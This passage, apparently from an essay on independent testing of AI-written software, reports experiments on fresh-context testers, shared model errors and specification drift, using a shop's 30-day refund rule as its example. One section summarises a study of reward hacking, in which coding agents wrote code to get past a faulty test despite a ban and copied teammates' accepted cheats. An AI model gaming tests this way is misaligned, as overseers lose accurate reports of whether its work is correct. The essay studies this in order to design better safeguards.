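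Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. A fresh session of the same model then tested the result in two stages. It first wrote tests from the specification without seeing the program. After Sion and April had frozen those tests, it saw the program and could add more. It also received up to six small changes to the program that its tests had missed, so that it could write tests to catch them. In other versions of this setup, the fresh session did only one of these stages, or GPT-5.5 did both.

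| Who wrote the tests? | Seeded faults caught, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Fresh context, specification only | 90.6% |
| Fresh context, with the program from the start | 93.7% |
| Fresh context, both stages | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, both stages | 85.1% |

For their main comparison, Sion and April looked at how often each set of tests caught each fault over the five runs. The fresh context with both stages did better on 11 faults, the builder's tests did better on one, and the other 34 were ties. If each of the 12 untied faults were equally likely to favour either side, a split at least this uneven would be rare:

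```
2 × (12 + 1) / 2^12 = 0.006
```

The benefit varied by service. Seven of the 11 faults came from room booking and four from documents and payments. For equipment loans, the builder and every version of the fresh Claude context caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

One requirement concerned customers who retry a payment. The software recognises a retry by a key sent with the payment, and it has to link that key to the user. A seeded fault linked the key to the login session instead, so a customer who logged out and tried again could pay twice. The builder had implemented the link correctly but never tested it. In ten chances to catch this fault or a similar one, the builder's tests caught none and the fresh context's tests caught six.

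Some of the improvement may have come from extra computation. For each finished service, the two-stage tests used about 126,000 more tokens (the pieces of text that models process) than the builder's tests. The fresh session given only the specification is closest to a model writing scenarios in advance. It used about 67,000 tokens and had a smaller advantage.

GPT-5.5 caught fewer faults than the fresh Claude context in 13 cases and more in none. This doesn't rule out using another provider's model as a tester, because Sion and April tried only one pair of models and couldn't separate the effect of changing provider from a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 also used only about 70,000 tokens, so it may have tested less thoroughly. In the finite-element study, the best result came from a coder and a tester from different providers, though that study couldn't isolate the effect of changing provider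 either.

### Questions and false alarms

The fresh context's questions may have been as useful as its tests. The stage that used only the specification produced at least one question in 91.1% of runs. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents and payments service. In most runs, the fresh Claude context's questions covered two of them: how to ignore case in letters outside the basic English alphabet, and whether an empty payment key is valid.

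Neither the builder, GPT-5.5, nor the fresh Claude context that saw the program from the start asked these questions. A program always does something with an empty key, so a tester that has seen the program may treat that behaviour as the answer. At the shop, the equivalent question is when the 30 days begin, and asking it would be more useful than adding another passing scenario.

Few of the verifiers' tests rejected correct behaviour, and most of those that did required something the specification left open. For example, some required the software to accept passwords containing characters it couldn't encode.

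A defect in Sion and April's test runner caused many more false alarms. The runner ran every test without arguments, so any test designed to run with several sets of values crashed on every program. These crashes accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that had appeared invalid. Before the correction, the two-stage tests would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs.

The defect was discovered because the builder could dispute a failure. In one run, it left its code unchanged and replied that the runner had called the tests without their arguments. The builder did not break any correct programs in response to the false alarms.

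The most important limit is that all 15 programs were correct until Sion and April seeded faults in them, so the builder had made no misreading for the fresh context to repeat or avoid. The experiment provides evidence that a fresh context can test behaviour the builder's tests missed, but no evidence about whether it would correctly interpret the 30 days as running from delivery.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

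Another provider's model repeats the agent's misreading only if it also gets the rule wrong and chooses the same wrong answer:

```
c = chance that the second model is also wrong
    × chance that its wrong answer is the same
```

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides evidence about the second part. On multiple-choice questions, the models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If a second model were also wrong on half of the rules the agent misread, *c* would be 0.5 × 0.87, or about 44%. A refund that the shop either accepts or refuses has only one wrong answer, so *c* would be 50%.

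Nogueira and colleagues combined model-written programs by majority vote. Groups of five raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the vote achieved less than 30% of that expected gain. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. When the researchers inspected the code by hand, they found that programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault.

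Those were contest problems with precise descriptions, so the shared failures didn't depend on ambiguous wording. Models make similar mistakes outside programming too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found weaker correlations on everyday calculations. The highest, 0.65, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which come from different companies.

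*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, which supports using another provider. But accurate models also made more similar errors. A team that replaces a weak tester with a strong one will therefore get fewer errors, but a larger share of those that remain may match the agent's.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), however, reports that different models, and even different sizes of one model, tend to produce different types of bug on the same task. This is consistent with the other results, because two programs can have different bugs and still fail on the same input. The finding suggests that a second model could catch some coding slips, even if it shares the first model's misreadings.

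Asking many models and taking a vote doesn't solve the problem. In the study of Colombian law, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, though with so many models some of those answers were probably lucky. When models disagree, it is therefore more useful to ask the manager than to count votes.

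No model in these studies wrote scenarios for an ambiguous business rule. The studies give good reason to expect shared misreadings, but they don't give a reliable value for *c*.

### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

Keeping the contexts apart also stops the scenario's author from seeing any shortcuts the builder has taken. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how such shortcuts spread. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could report the faulty test but were forbidden to write code to get past it.

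In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents who could read a record of their teammates' work, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record also cheated. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows the next agent a method that gets past the test.

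The experiment most relevant to a fresh context gave agents a second problem and an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Clearing the conversation removed most of the effect, even though the notes carried over some information.

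The 32% is high partly because of one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it. A team should avoid giving that instruction to either the builder or the tester.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) ran Claude Code 200 times on a project containing an approved test hack. None of the runs copied or removed the hack.

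Vaid's agents copied deliberate cheats while writing code, so the result may not carry over to honest mistakes in scenarios. It is still plausible that a tester who sees an accepted refund test based on the order date will treat that date as settled.

### When one tool drafts everything

In some specification-driven tools, agents handle the whole process, turning a request into a specification, a plan, a list of tasks and finally code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) discusses GitHub's Spec Kit, which has a command for each of these steps. Farrag also considers a form of BDD in which agents write the scenarios, the step definitions and the software, while people mainly review whether the scenarios are complete. Farrag says the main risk is specification drift, in which the scenarios subtly diverge from what stakeholders want because agents have replaced the close collaboration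 that BDD assumes.

At the shop, drift might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Request | Items can be returned within 30 days |
| Acceptance criterion | Customers can return items within 30 days of purchase |
| Scenario | An order placed on 1 March, with a refund refused on 5 April |
| Step definition | Creates an order with an order date only |
| Code | Counts the days from the order date |

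The words "of purchase" introduce the error, and every later stage is consistent with them. Spec Kit has a command that checks whether its documents are consistent and cover one another, but these documents would probably pass. Someone has to compare the criterion with the shop's actual policy to find the error.

Farrag supports the account of drift with argument rather than measurements. Farrag also reports a trial of Spec Kit with 14 engineers on three projects. Rollbacks, in which a team withdraws a faulty release, fell from 2–4 to 0–1 a month, and late fixes fell from 3–5 to 1–2 per work cycle. The trial had no comparison group, and better AI models may explain part of the change. The results suggest that writing specifications can be worthwhile, but the trial didn't measure how often those specifications departed from what users needed.

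TDAD, another system Farrag discusses, uses one agent to turn a written description into tests and a second to revise an AI agent's instructions until the tests pass. It then uses mutation testing to check the tests, which score 86–100%. But tests can detect small changes and still require the wrong behaviour. For an order placed on 1 March, the shop's mistaken agent could write one scenario in which the shop accepts a refund request on 31 March and another in which it refuses one on 1 April. Together they would catch a change from 30 days to 29 or 31, but the 30 days would still run from the wrong date.

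The software company Akka claims that a test derived from the requirement will fail when the system doesn't meet the requirement, whatever produced the code. That is true only if whoever derived the test understood the requirement. Even when a person corrects an agent, the agent can write a test that doesn't check the correction. In an example from freeCodeCamp, a user tells an agent to identify duplicate files by their content instead of their names. The agent could then write a test that checks only whether the program returns a list, which would pass even if the program still compared names.

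### A report from Swamp

Martinelli's *Who Owns the Test Oracle?* (2026), a post on a software consultant's website that credits Claude as its writer, summarises Paul Stack's account of Swamp, a project where agents write all the code. Swamp had more than 12,000 passing unit tests. A separate set of user acceptance tests ran about 2,000 times and found real defects in 80 of those runs, or 4%. The unit tests had caught none of these defects.

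This is useful evidence that a different set of tests can catch what an agent's unit tests miss. But several runs may have found the same defect, and the summary doesn't separate misreadings from ordinary faults that appear only when parts of a product run together. Stack argues that independence depends on where the expected results come from and who can change them, and he doesn't attribute the benefit to the type of test.

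Under Stack's approach, the agent can maintain the set-up code and the parts of a test that find buttons on a page, but someone outside the building process has to review changes to expected values or to the list of features the tests cover. Martinelli has added a similar rule to a set of tools for coding agents. When the code disagrees with a value in the specification, the agent must leave the test failing and report both values. The earlier instructions were to run the tests and check that they passed, and they didn't cover what to do if the tests failed.

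### What model-written scenarios can still catch

A model that has misread one rule can still write useful scenarios about others. Its scenarios can also catch its own coding mistakes. Suppose the model counts a 30-day limit from the wrong date in both the scenarios and the code. If it also mistakenly writes code that allows only 29 days, a scenario for the thirtieth day will still fail.

Model-written scenarios are also useful against regressions, where a later change breaks something that worked. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared tests on 29 real Python bugs. Model-written tests caught 20, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5. The comparison heavily favoured the model, which received a description of each bug and its fix, while people had written general tests without that information. The result still supports asking an agent for a new test each time someone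 finds and fixes a bug.

*From What to How* (He, Chen and Cao, 2026) found that model-written acceptance tests ran about as much of the code in 30 Java projects as human-written tests did. But running a line of code doesn't establish that its result is right, and even the agent's mistaken refund scenario runs the line that counts the days. The models also had access to the correct program. The researchers had clarified words such as "within" in the requirements because people can misunderstand them, which removed the type of ambiguity that causes the shop's problem.

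Writing down the expected behaviour can also reveal a forgotten rule. *The Verification Bottleneck in AI-Generated Software* (2026) describes a specification, written before the code, that limited each reset link to one use, a rule missing from the original request. The agent's first version failed when someone reused a link, and the agent fixed it after receiving a plain-English description of the failed step. A model could plausibly suggest this rule because many websites follow it, but it would be much less likely to suggest that this shop honours its vouchers for 24 months.

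For ambiguous rules, the team can ask the model in several fresh contexts what should happen to the lamp and look for differing answers. If each context independently has an 80% chance of repeating the builder's misreading, a single answer would differ from the builder's 20% of the time, but at least one of three would differ 49% of the time (1 − 0.8^3). The team could then ask the manager which answer is right. But if the model always counts from the order date, all three answers will match the builder's, and the team will have no reason to ask.
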